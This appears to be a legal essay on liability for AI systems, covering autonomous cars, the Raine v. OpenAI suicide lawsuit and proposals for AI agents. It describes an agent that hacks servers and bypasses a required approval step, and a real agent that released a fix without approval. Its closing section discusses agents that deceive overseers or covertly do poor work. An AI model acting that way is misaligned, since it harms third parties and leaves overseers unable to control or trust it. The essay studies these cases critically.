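| Britain: the insurer against the manufacturer | £600,000, if it proves negligence or a defect | Probably nothing |
| EU: the man against the manufacturer | €600,000, if the car was defective | Probably nothing |

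In the first version, the car's compliance with the speed limit and the rules on priority doesn't help the British insurer. The court treats the car's behaviour as the insurer's fault and then considers how much the man contributed. The 40% figure is invented, but British judges tend to put much of the responsibility on whoever is driving. Morgan quotes a 2002 appeal judgment on the high burden on drivers because "a car is potentially a dangerous weapon". A court might well take the same approach to a car that drives itself.

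Under the EU directive, the man has to show that people are entitled to expect a driverless car to brake for someone in plain view. He should succeed. The manufacturer could not use the compliance defence, because no traffic rule required the car to keep going.

In the second version, the car probably provided the safety that people could expect, so the EU claim against the manufacturer fails. The man might still recover some compensation in Britain if a court decides that a car can cause an accident without driving badly, though his own carelessness would justify a large reduction in the amount.

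The injured pedestrian might also recover from the car's insurer in much of the EU, because national traffic laws exist alongside the directive. In Germany a vehicle's keeper is liable for injuries even when not at fault, though the victim's carelessness can reduce the award, sometimes to nothing. Pedestrians are better protected in France, where they normally recover in full unless their own inexcusable fault was the sole cause of the accident. In either country, a pedestrian would probably claim from the insurer first and leave the insurer to argue with the manufacturer about whether the car was defective.

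## A chatbot that followed its specification: Raine v. OpenAI

In *Raine v. OpenAI*, the developer wrote the rules itself, whereas most of the rules in the driving cases came from legislatures or regulators. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide on 11 April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, filed their *Complaint* (2025) in San Francisco Superior Court on 26 August. They claim, in both strict liability and negligence, that ChatGPT had a defective design and inadequate warnings. They also sue for wrongful death and unfair business practices, and bring the claims Adam could have brought had he lived.

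No court has yet decided whether the Raines' account is true. In their *First Amended Complaint*, filed later that year, they allege that Adam began using ChatGPT for schoolwork in September 2024 and came to treat it as his closest confidant. They say that by January 2025 it was giving him information about suicide methods. They also allege that he once wrote that he wanted someone to find a sign of his plans and stop him, and that ChatGPT urged him to keep the sign hidden.

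### What the specification said about self-harm

OpenAI sets out how its models should behave in a document called the Model Spec. Uber's car was programmed with its braking delay, but OpenAI trains its models to follow the document, and a model can learn a rule imperfectly. The Raines quote three versions of OpenAI's rules.

| Date | Wording on self-harm | What the Raines say about it |
|---|---|---|
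| July 2022 | Refuse requests for content that "promotes, encourages, or depicts" self-harm | ChatGPT had to refuse any discussion of suicide |
| 8 May 2024 | Let users feel heard, encourage them to seek support and offer crisis resources; do not "change or quit the conversation" | OpenAI dropped the refusal rule five days before launching GPT-4o, the model Adam used |
| 12 February 2025 | Do not "encourage or enable self-harm"; try to prevent imminent harm; never change or quit the conversation | OpenAI took self-harm off its list of disallowed content and merely urged extra care |

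The Raines probably overstate the 2022 rule, because a boy who says he feels hopeless is not asking for content that promotes or depicts self-harm. A flat refusal could also leave someone in distress with nobody to talk to, so OpenAI had a plausible reason for telling the model to stay in the conversation.

The plaintiffs' objection to the combination of later rules is stronger. They allege that the Model Spec required ChatGPT to refuse requests for help with self-harm, but also to "assume best intentions" and not to ask users what they intended. A model that cannot ask about intent will struggle to recognise which requests to refuse.

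The February revision cannot explain all the alleged answers about methods, because they began in January. The Raines point out that after the revision Adam's use rose from a few dozen chats a day to more than 300 by April. That fits their theory, but a worsening crisis could have caused the same increase.

### What the monitoring had flagged

According to the Raines, OpenAI's moderation software scored every message and image for signs of self-harm and flagged 377 messages, 181 of them with more than 50% confidence and 23 with more than 90%. The number of flagged messages rose from two or three a week in December 2024 to more than 20 a week by April. ChatGPT's memory had stored Adam's age, and the Raines say it recognised injuries in photographs he uploaded. Yet they say the software gave his last image a risk score of zero.

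The Raines allege that OpenAI never stopped a conversation, although ChatGPT routinely refuses requests for copyrighted text. They also say ChatGPT assumed innocent intent with each new message. If so, the failure resembles the one in Tempe, where Uber's software kept discarding Elaine Herzberg's past positions. A single message with a 50% score is weak evidence of danger, but hundreds of them from one teenager, arriving at a rising rate, are much stronger evidence.

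The Raines allege that the software scored messages in real time, which would support a claim that OpenAI knew of the danger. They allege only that OpenAI's technology could have analysed patterns across whole conversations. That would show what OpenAI should have known, which is enough for negligence.

OpenAI's testing may have missed a weakness in GPT-4o's safeguards during long conversations. Citing a document that OpenAI published with a later model, the Raines say GPT-4o scored 100% on handling requests for self-harm instructions in single-message tests, but 73.5% in longer conversations. The two tests may have differed in difficulty as well as length. But on the day the Raines sued, OpenAI wrote that it had learned over time that its safeguards "can sometimes be less reliable in long interactions". If it knew this before April 2025, it could have foreseen both that a vulnerable user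 might come to harm and how its safeguards would fail.

### OpenAI's answer

In its court response on 25 November 2025, OpenAI called the death a tragedy and denied that ChatGPT had caused it, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025). The company said the chatbot had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had told it he'd had recurring suicidal thoughts for several years before using it. MLex's *OpenAI answers US chatbot safety complaint from family of Adam Raine* (2025) reports that OpenAI also said he had told ChatGPT he had repeatedly reached out to people in his life.

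OpenAI also relied on its terms of use. PC Gamer quotes a passage from the filing in which the company says users must follow policies that prohibit using ChatGPT for suicide or self-harm. *OpenAI denies liability in teen suicide lawsuit, cites ‘misuse’ of ChatGPT* reports that the company also invoked Section 230, a federal law that shields online services from liability for content that others provide. That defence looks doubtful for sentences that ChatGPT composed. OpenAI says the chats quoted in the original complaint need more context, but it gave that context to the court under seal, so outsiders cannot check either side's reading.

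### A hundred referrals

Both sides' figures could be correct. A hundred referrals among 377 flagged messages would be roughly one for every four, although the totals do not show which messages received one. Each referral complied with the instruction to offer crisis resources. The Raines' case is about ChatGPT's other replies, and about the fact that OpenAI's software was recording the danger as it grew. After dozens of referrals, OpenAI had reason to doubt that another would be enough.

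If the allegations are accurate, ChatGPT followed the Model Spec's requirements to stay in the conversation and offer crisis resources, but broke its prohibition on enabling self-harm. The Raines nevertheless plead that it was "functioning exactly as designed". This makes sense as a design claim, because OpenAI chose the training, the memory and the lack of any automatic stop.

The simplest precaution would have been for ChatGPT to keep talking to Adam but refuse to give him dangerous information. The quoted rules did not require it to give that information, just as right of way did not require the car in the opening example to keep going. The rules did prevent ChatGPT from taking another precaution, ending the conversation, but OpenAI had imposed that ban itself.

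Human review is a harder case. Suppose it costs $20 for a trained person to read a heavily flagged conversation, and a death does $5 million of harm. Under Hand's formula, review is worthwhile if it prevents at least one death for every 250,000 conversations read. But the burden includes more than the reviewer's wages. People lose privacy, a mistaken call to the police can do harm, and teenagers who expect a report to their parents may stop confiding in anyone. Intervening only after a sustained pattern of flags would reduce these harms.

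The Raines also cite a September 2025 letter from clinicians who wanted ChatGPT to tell suicidal users that it is not human and to direct them to someone they trust or, in the United States, to the 988 crisis line. OpenAI could reply that ChatGPT had already given Adam many such referrals.

### The specification as a defence and as evidence

OpenAI could not use the Model Spec as a regulatory compliance defence, because no legislature or agency had weighed the risks and approved it. When Adam died, no federal standard governed how a chatbot should respond to a suicidal user. Under the reasoning in *Fonda*, a company's own rules cannot set its legal duty, and under *Barker*, a product can be defective even if it matches its plans. If OpenAI argued that ChatGPT had followed the Model Spec, the Raines would answer that the Model Spec was part of the defect.

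California now requires one such precaution. Under a statute in force since January 2026, operators of companion chatbots must have a protocol that includes referring suicidal users to crisis services. If the statute covers a product like ChatGPT, a developer could cite its compliance in a later case, but normally only as evidence that it took reasonable care.

The Model Spec helps the Raines more than it helps OpenAI, because its instructions for conversations about suicide are evidence that OpenAI expected such conversations. In the February 2025 version, OpenAI wrote that the assistant "might cause harm by simply following user or developer instructions", and gave self-harm instructions as an example. The terms of use support the same inference, since OpenAI evidently anticipated the use it prohibited. The 2022 refusal rule could also help show that a stricter design was feasible, though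 not that it would have been safer.

In *Fonda*, the court did not let the jury treat a company's rules as proof of the care it owed. But in *Dillenbeck v. City of Los Angeles* (1968), California's Supreme Court let jurors consider a police department's safety rules as evidence of due care. Justice Mitchell's worry about punishing companies that write cautious rules still applies. It has less force when plaintiffs use a rule only to prove that the company foresaw the danger, because the jury can then decide for itself what precautions were reasonable.

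### Causation and the user's own fault

The best precedent for OpenAI may be *Nally v. Grace Community Church* (1988). The parents of a young man who had died by suicide sued the pastors who had counselled him. California's Supreme Court held that counsellors who were not therapists had no legal duty to refer him to a professional. OpenAI could argue that it owes ChatGPT's users no greater duty than a pastor owes the people he counsels. But the pastors weren't selling a product, and they were accused of failing to prevent a death, whereas the Raines allege that ChatGPT actively contributed to one.

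California courts have sometimes treated suicide as an independent act that breaks the causal link between a defendant's negligence and the death. In *Tate v. Canonica* (1960), an appeal court made an exception for negligence that causes an impulse the person cannot control. Adam's earlier suicidal thoughts support OpenAI's argument that he might have died anyway, but they do not defeat the claim by themselves, because the Raines need to prove only that ChatGPT was a substantial factor in his death, not the sole cause. If he described this history to ChatGPT, as OpenAI says he did, it also makes the harm more foreseeable.

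California's pure comparative fault rule applies to strict product liability as well as negligence, so a jury could reduce the award for any fault it assigned to Adam. It would compare him with a reasonably careful 16-year-old, not an adult. A good argument for assigning him none is that a suicidal user's self-harm is the danger the safeguards were meant to address. New Jersey's Supreme Court accepted similar reasoning in *Cowan v. Doering* (1988), which involved a patient whom hospital staff knew to be at risk. But OpenAI had not taken Adam on as a patient, and a California court need not follow a New Jersey decision.

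The terms of use add little to this defence. A clause forbidding self-harm is unlikely to protect someone who is already suicidal, and California generally lets minors cancel their contracts. At most, the breach is evidence that Adam misused ChatGPT, and manufacturers must allow for misuse they can foresee.

### Whether ChatGPT is a product

The strict liability claims also depend on whether ChatGPT is a product. OpenAI has argued in court filings that ChatGPT is a service, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). If OpenAI is right, the Raines keep their negligence claims but lose the advantage of *Barker*, which makes a manufacturer justify its design.

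The leading American decision is *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a federal case in Florida about another company's chatbot. In May 2025 the judge let claims of defective design and inadequate warnings proceed. Commentators differ on how much she decided. An article on Mondaq describes the question of whether a chatbot is a product as still open, while Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety* (2026) describes the court as treating a chatbot as a product where the claims concerned its design rather than its ideas or expression. Both descriptions are defensible, since a ruling at that stage decides only whether a case may continue. The parties settled before the court reached the merits.

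The distinction between design and expression favours the Raines' claim about monitoring. An objection to a particular sentence is easy to characterise as an objection to speech, but a system that scores messages for danger and has no way to act on the total score looks more like a product with a design defect, such as a machine without a safety guard.

*OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (MLex, 2026) reports that a San Francisco judge coordinated 12 wrongful-death suits against OpenAI in February 2026. By December the group had grown to 33 suits under Judge Ethan Schulman. One of the newest suits concerns Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old in Lebanon who died in April 2026. OpenAI will find it harder to call his death unforeseeable because it had received the Raines' complaint eight months earlier.

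A federal court may separately answer some of the same questions in *Lyons v. OpenAI*, a case over the suicide of a man who had killed his mother. Daily Journal (2026) reports that Judge Seeborg refused in April to pause that case. In *Raine*, no trial date, settlement or ruling on defect or causation had been reported by early December 2026.

### The states' lawsuits

On 14 October 2026, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI in their own state courts. Florida had sued in June. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes the main charge as making unfounded claims of safety, especially to parents. The states allege that ChatGPT encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. They also accuse OpenAI of collecting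 children's data without proper consent.

*The state enforcement playbook is already spreading beyond social media* (Zweifel-Keegan) identifies state laws against unfair and deceptive practices as the legal basis for state enforcement. Claims under these laws avoid some of the Raines' difficulties, because a state that proves OpenAI misled consumers generally doesn't have to show that ChatGPT is a product or that it caused a particular death. But a penalty paid to a state does not compensate a bereaved family.

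In *Raine*, OpenAI's published specification is evidence of what the company foresaw, while in a deception case a state could treat it as a statement to the public about how ChatGPT behaves. OpenAI could answer that the specification describes what the company intends and doesn't guarantee how ChatGPT will behave. If courts rejected that answer, developers would have a reason to publish vaguer rules, which would make their systems harder to assess.

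*Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) quotes OpenAI's reply to the states that it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections" that many other AI products lack. The company accepts that no system is perfect and wants to work with states on industry-wide policies. In August, it had introduced ChatGPT for Teens, which has stronger safeguards and parental controls. Those features do not show that its earlier safety claims were accurate, and under *The T. J. Hooper*, doing better than competitors does not prove reasonable care.

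The states also raise concerns about AI agents that commit computer crimes or deceive people against their users' intentions. Such agents do harm by departing from their instructions, which is the reverse of the danger the Raines describe. Iowa brings a separate count over OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents.

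## Proposals for AI agents: duties of care, safe harbours and strict liability

*Legal Responsibility for AI Agents* (2026), a discussion paper from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), works through a hypothetical case in which an agent departs from its instructions. It draws on a working group of more than 20 lawyers, academics and company representatives.

Alice uses a personal-assistant agent from Company Y. She tells it to sign her up for a popular class when booking opens at midnight. Her card details are in a document she stores with a cloud provider, Z, but Z's service is down for maintenance at that hour. The agent hacks Z's servers to get the card details. The hack prolongs Z's outage and exposes other customers' files, and some of those customers lose money to identity thieves.

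Alice had told the agent to ask her before any high-impact action. In its written reasoning, the agent judged the hack to be high-impact but noted that Alice was asleep and the class might fill up. In its terms of use, Y warned that the agent might act unexpectedly and made users responsible for whatever the agent did.

### The case in negligence

IMDA's group started with what each party controlled and what it could reasonably have done.

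| Party | What it controlled | What reasonable care might include |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | The model's training and safety tests | Training it to follow instructions and refuse illegal acts; disclosing remaining weaknesses |
| Maker of the browser tool | How the tool carries out clicks and typing | Possibly blocking sites known to be harmful; the tool itself worked properly |
| Company Y | The agent's design, tools and approval steps | Testing for illegal acts; building in human approval; disclosing risks |
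| Alice | Her instructions and supervision | Telling the agent to ask first, which she did |
| Z | Its own servers | Industry-standard security, which it had |

Alice seems to have done what anyone could expect of a non-technical user, since an agent that needs constant watching is of little use. The claim against Y looks strongest. Alice's instruction was only text, which the model could weigh against the risk of missing the class. Y could have added a separate control that blocked sensitive actions until she pressed a button. IMDA describes a real incident that makes this sort of failure foreseeable. An agent fixed a software bug, could not reach the head of engineering for approval because he was off work, and found a way to release the fix anyway.

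Y has a good argument that it owed Z's customers no duty of care, because it had no dealings with them and Singapore's courts require a close enough relationship between the parties. Y could also argue that nobody expects a booking assistant to attack a cloud provider, but courts generally ask whether the type of harm was foreseeable, and how it happened matters much less. In IMDA's example, a trading agent steals from other users' accounts. The company using it may not foresee theft, but it can foresee financial loss. *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable*, an article on American negligence law, similarly argues that a developer should not escape liability just because the chain of events was novel. The argument is persuasive for an agent with a browser and someone's card details, although a court that defined the harm as broadly as "financial loss" would find almost everything foreseeable.

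Proof is another obstacle. The agent's written reasoning suggests that a better instruction from Alice would have made no difference, but such reasoning does not always reflect how a model reached its decision. Y's terms of use may bind Alice, but they help Y less against Z and its customers, who never agreed to them.

If Y had followed official guidance on AI agents, it could use that as evidence of reasonable care, which might be enough to win. If every party took reasonable care, Z and its customers would bear their own losses, even though they had no part in the decision to use an agent.

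### The same case under strict liability

Members of IMDA's group disagreed about strict liability. In one version the group considered, a single company pays the victims first, then recovers contributions from the others according to how much each controlled. The group also considered capping liability or limiting it by distance from the agent. Suppose Z loses S$200,000, its customers lose S$800,000, and the victims can prove causation.

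| Rule | What the victims receive |
|---|---|
| Negligence, and everyone took care | Nothing |
| Negligence, and Y failed to test the agent properly | S$1,000,000, if Y owed them all a duty |
| Strict liability, with Y paying first | S$1,000,000 |
| Strict liability with a cap of S$500,000 | S$500,000 |
| Strict liability only to those the agent affects directly | S$200,000, all to Z |

A company that followed the guidance would therefore owe the victims as much as one that ignored it. Some members worried that this would discourage companies from investing in safety. Others replied that even a careful company has chosen to release a product it knows to be unpredictable. The worry about investment seems overstated, because a strictly liable company avoids paying damages for every accident it prevents. If better testing costs S$1 million and prevents five hacks of this size, the company is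 S$4 million better off.

Open-ended liability is a more serious problem. An agent on the open internet can harm people its developer has no connection with, and the total damages may exceed what a small company could pay or insure. A cap on liability helps but leaves some victims uncompensated. In *Untangling AI Liability*, Abraham and Sharkey (2026) reject a single rule for all of AI and would choose among negligence, product liability, strict liability and legislation according to the use and the type of harm.

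### Ramakrishnan's defence of negligence

Ramakrishnan (2026), in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, gives a qualified defence of negligence as the main rule for foundation models, the general-purpose models on which most AI agents run. Developers can do harm without selling anything, for example by using a dangerous model internally or letting someone steal it. A duty of reasonable care covers those cases, but product liability may not. He also thinks strict liability could lead developers to withhold useful capabilities, because they would pay for the harm a model does without receiving the full value of its benefits to society.

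He is sceptical of treating developers or users like employers who are liable for their employees' wrongs. Suppose a user sends an agent to buy party supplies, and it defrauds somebody in an unrelated conversation. An employer is not normally liable for an employee's act so far outside the job.

Existing negligence law would not help that victim either. In the United States, people usually have no duty to avoid causing a stranger purely financial loss. In *Ultramares v. Touche* (1931), New York's highest court refused to let a lender recover in negligence from accountants whose careless audit it had relied on. Ramakrishnan would fill the gap with a new duty on developers to take care not to release agents whose actions would be crimes or intentional wrongs if a person did them. He finds some support in *Moore Charitable Foundation v. PJT Partners* (2023), in which the same court let victims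 of a banker's fraud sue his employer for negligent supervision because it should have known he was a risk.

He would also let jurors infer negligence from a model's behaviour alone if it did something that would be seriously unlawful for a human, or violated clear expectations of safety. In Alice's case, the hack itself would be enough to get a claim to the jury. Under the milder version of this rule, jurors could infer negligence but would not have to, so a company that had followed good guidance could still persuade them that it had been careful. The rule would spare victims the cost of finding an expert, which matters because many qualified experts have worked for the leading developers or depend on them for access to models.

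### Autonomy as an excuse

Kolt (2026), in *Governing AI Agents*, uses agency law, which governs people who act on behalf of others, as an analogy for AI agents but warns against applying it naively. A person's liability for an agent's wrongs depends partly on how much control they have over the agent. If the same rule applied to AI agents, companies could reduce their liability by giving up control.

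Kolt would instead consider who was best able to prevent the harm and who has the resources to put it right. He also draws on the rule that makes people liable for carelessly choosing, training or supervising an agent. The rule covers only foreseeable harm, and Kolt doubts whether that limit suits systems that behave unpredictably.

In a California court, AB 316, which added section 1714.46 to the Civil Code, would stop Y from arguing that the agent had hacked Z on its own. Y could still contest foreseeability and causation or blame the model's developer. Y could also show that it had taken reasonable care, because the statute removes a defence without making anyone strictly liable. Courts may find it hard to separate the arguments the statute allows from the one it forbids. "Nobody could have predicted that the agent would do this" is an argument about foreseeability, but it relies on much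 the same facts as the forbidden argument.

*Liability for AI Agents* (Herbosch, 2025) argues that AI agents are similar enough to traditional products for courts to adjust tort law instead of replacing it. Herbosch compares uncertainty about what caused an agent's error with medical cases in which nobody can be sure that better treatment would have saved the patient. He would also classify inadequate training data as a manufacturing defect. This would help victims a good deal, because developers could not escape liability by showing that they had taken care. But poor training data affects every copy of a model in the same way, which makes it look more like a design defect.

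### Agents that refuse to break the law

In *Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) propose designing agents to obey human laws and refuse illegal acts even if their users order them. Such an agent would not have hacked Z's servers, because doing so is a crime.

The proposal is less helpful when the harmful act is legal. No traffic law expressly required the car in the opening example to give up its right of way, and the allegations in *Raine* mostly concern how ChatGPT answered, not any statute it broke. The designers could include the general duty of reasonable care among the laws an agent must follow. The car would then have to slow down for the pedestrian, but it would also have to weigh risks in each situation, and the proposal would lose much of the clarity that makes it attractive. Kolt similarly argues that a rule against illegal conduct is useful, but that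 agents will need subtler rules for interpreting what people want.

### Safe harbours for developers

A safe harbour gives compliance more weight than any of these proposals, because a company that meets the stated conditions gains protection from liability. American legislators have tried several versions.

Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced the RISE Act in June 2025 to protect developers whose products doctors, lawyers and other professionals use to serve clients. A 2025 version of California's SB 813 would have let developers seek certification from private bodies designated by the state's attorney general. Texas has enacted a narrower defence in its Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, which took effect in January 2026.

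| Measure | Condition | Protection | If the harm was foreseeable |
|---|---|---|---|
| RISE Act | The developer publishes details of the model and its specification, and tells professionals about known failures | Immunity from civil claims over errors in professional use | Immunity survives ordinary carelessness but not recklessness |
| SB 813 (2025 version) | A private body has certified the model | A presumption that the developer took reasonable care, in claims for personal injury or property damage | The victim can rebut the presumption |
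| Texas statute | One route is to follow a recognised risk framework and find the violation through internal review | A defence against the state's enforcement action | An injured person's negligence claim is unaffected |

The RISE Act will lapse on 3 January 2027 unless Congress passes it first. California's legislature did not pass SB 813 in 2025.

The main argument for safe harbours is certainty, since developers can comply when they know what they have to do. Private certifiers may also update their standards faster than a legislature could. *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* adds that American innovation has often flourished where liability was limited, citing COVID vaccines, rocket launches and mobile-phone towers. The vaccine comparison is incomplete, though, because Congress combined the manufacturers' immunity with a federal compensation programme, and none of the three measures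 discussed here creates one.

Critics object that a safe harbour moves the loss to someone else. Suppose a developer warns doctors that its diagnostic agent sometimes misses dangerous drug interactions. A doctor relies on the agent, and a patient is injured because it missed one. Under the RISE Act, the developer would be immune unless it had been reckless, even if a cheap fix had been available. The patient could sue the doctor, but would recover nothing if it was reasonable to rely on the agent.

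Developers that follow good standards already get some protection. According to *Catastrophic Liability* (2025), voluntary frameworks can carry weight in American negligence cases. Immunity therefore makes the most difference when a developer met the conditions for it but a reasonable developer would have done more, which is also when the victim's claim is strongest. SB 813's presumption is easier to defend than the RISE Act's immunity, because it saves a careful developer some of the cost of proving that it took care but still lets the victim point to an obvious danger that the certifier missed.

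Rhode Island's S0358 takes the opposite approach. According to AI Frontiers' *We're Not Ready for AI Liability*, the bill would make developers liable to people who were not using the model if it did something that would be negligent or intentional wrongdoing in a human. A developer could be liable even if it had taken reasonable care, so certification would give it little protection.

### A purchasing agent that keeps to its limits

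Buying things is one of the first tasks people gave AI agents. ARI's *The Stick the Carrot and the Net* (2025) mentions reports that OpenAI's early agent Operator spent a user's money without authorisation. A hard spending limit would contain most such errors, but it would not help if the agent stayed within its limits and a stranger lost money.

Suppose a small electronics shop lets an agent buy stock from any seller on an online marketplace, up to $5,000 an order. The agent finds a seller offering batches of ten new laptops, which normally cost $10,000, for $4,000. The seller has no laptops. Each time the agent pays, the seller orders ten from a large retailer on a school's credit account and has them sent to the shop, and the retailer bills the school $10,000.

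The low price is the only sign of trouble at first. Then the first delivery arrives with a packing slip that names the school as the buyer, and the shop scans the slip into the agent's records. After the third order, the school publishes a warning that someone is ordering laptops in its name. The agent can read all of this, and every purchase is within its permissions.

With invented probabilities, Hand's formula gives a rough idea of what the agent should do. A legitimate order would earn the shop $3,000. Profit from a fraudulent order does not count, because the shop has no right to it.

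| Evidence so far | Chance of fraud | Expected loss to the school from the next order | Expected legitimate profit lost by stopping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low price | 2% | $200 | $2,940 |
| Packing slip names the school | 30% | $3,000 | $2,100 |
| School's public warning | 90% | $9,000 | $300 |

Before the first order, stopping would cost more than it saved, but asking the shop's owner might take five minutes, worth perhaps $5. With an expected loss of $200, asking is easily worthwhile if the owner is likely to spot the problem. But Kolt points out that requests for clarification make delegating less valuable, and an owner who gets 50 questions a day will start approving everything without reading it. The agent therefore needs a threshold for asking, and a price 60% below normal seems reasonable.

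After the packing slip arrives, the agent should hold further orders until the owner has looked into the slip. After the school's warning, it should stop buying from this seller and tell the owner why. If the owner tells it to keep buying, it should refuse, because the shop would then be knowingly helping a fraud.

An agent that only avoided illegal acts might not stop until this last stage, after placing three orders and costing the school $30,000. An agent that stopped buying after the packing slip would have limited the loss to $10,000. It is also uncertain when buying becomes illegal, because that may depend on who knew what. In *Quoine v. B2C2* (2020), a case about a trading program, Singapore's highest court looked at what the programmer knew when writing the program. Under that approach, the shop would count as knowing nothing, because no programmer had heard of the school. A dissenting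 judge asked what a reasonable trader aware of the circumstances would have thought, and such a trader would have noticed the packing slip. The dissent's approach seems better suited to AI agents, which make choices that their programmers never considered. As IMDA notes, the program in *Quoine* followed fixed rules, so the decision may not extend to AI agents.

Warning the school directly is harder to justify than warning the owner. A human agent has duties of loyalty and confidentiality to the person they work for, and a false accusation could ruin an honest seller. The owner could agree in advance that the agent may report suspected fraud to the marketplace. There is little case for letting the agent override people, for example by freezing the seller's account or cancelling orders at the retailer. The agent can already prevent further losses through this shop by not buying, and even after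 the school's warning, the seller would be innocent one time in ten.

The law currently gives the shop and the developer little reason to build an agent this careful. The school has lost money but suffered no physical damage, and it has no relationship with either, so an American court would probably dismiss a negligence claim. Ramakrishnan's proposed duty would cover an agent that committed fraud, but this one only paid a fraudster. He also suggests basing the duty on clear expectations of safety, and the school might do better by arguing that the agent violated those. The RISE Act would not affect the claim because a shopkeeper is not the kind of professional it covers, and neither would SB 813, which was limited to injury and property damage.

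### Agents that object in secret

A duty to avoid harm requires agents to act on their own judgment of a situation, which they may do badly or covertly. Kolt notes that AI agents can already deceive people, including by strategically withholding information. Ramakrishnan adds that leading models have shown strong tendencies to deceive in some tests.

Suppose a company gives an agent a task that the agent considers unethical. If the agent refuses openly, the staff can answer the objection or give the work to someone else. If it appears to cooperate but does the work badly, they can do neither, and they may rely on the poor results.

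A purchasing agent that behaved like this might tell the shop's owner that the laptops were out of stock. If its suspicion was right, the owner would not learn of the fraud and might buy from the same seller by hand. If it was wrong, an honest seller would lose business without a chance to explain. An agent's duty to avoid harm should therefore include saying that it has stopped and why, and the developer should test that it does both. Alice's agent made the opposite mistake by acting on its own view of what she wanted when it should have waited for her.

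Liability could make such problems harder to discover. If a developer tested its agents for covert failures and found some, a plaintiff injured by such a failure could argue the company knew of the risk, so developers may prefer not to look. Ramakrishnan considers this a serious weakness of relying on tort law. He suggests legislatures consider extra damages against developers that fail to investigate or disclose harm. But he doubts any change to liability rules would be enough, and wants regulators or independent experts to check developers' safety work before anyone is hurt.
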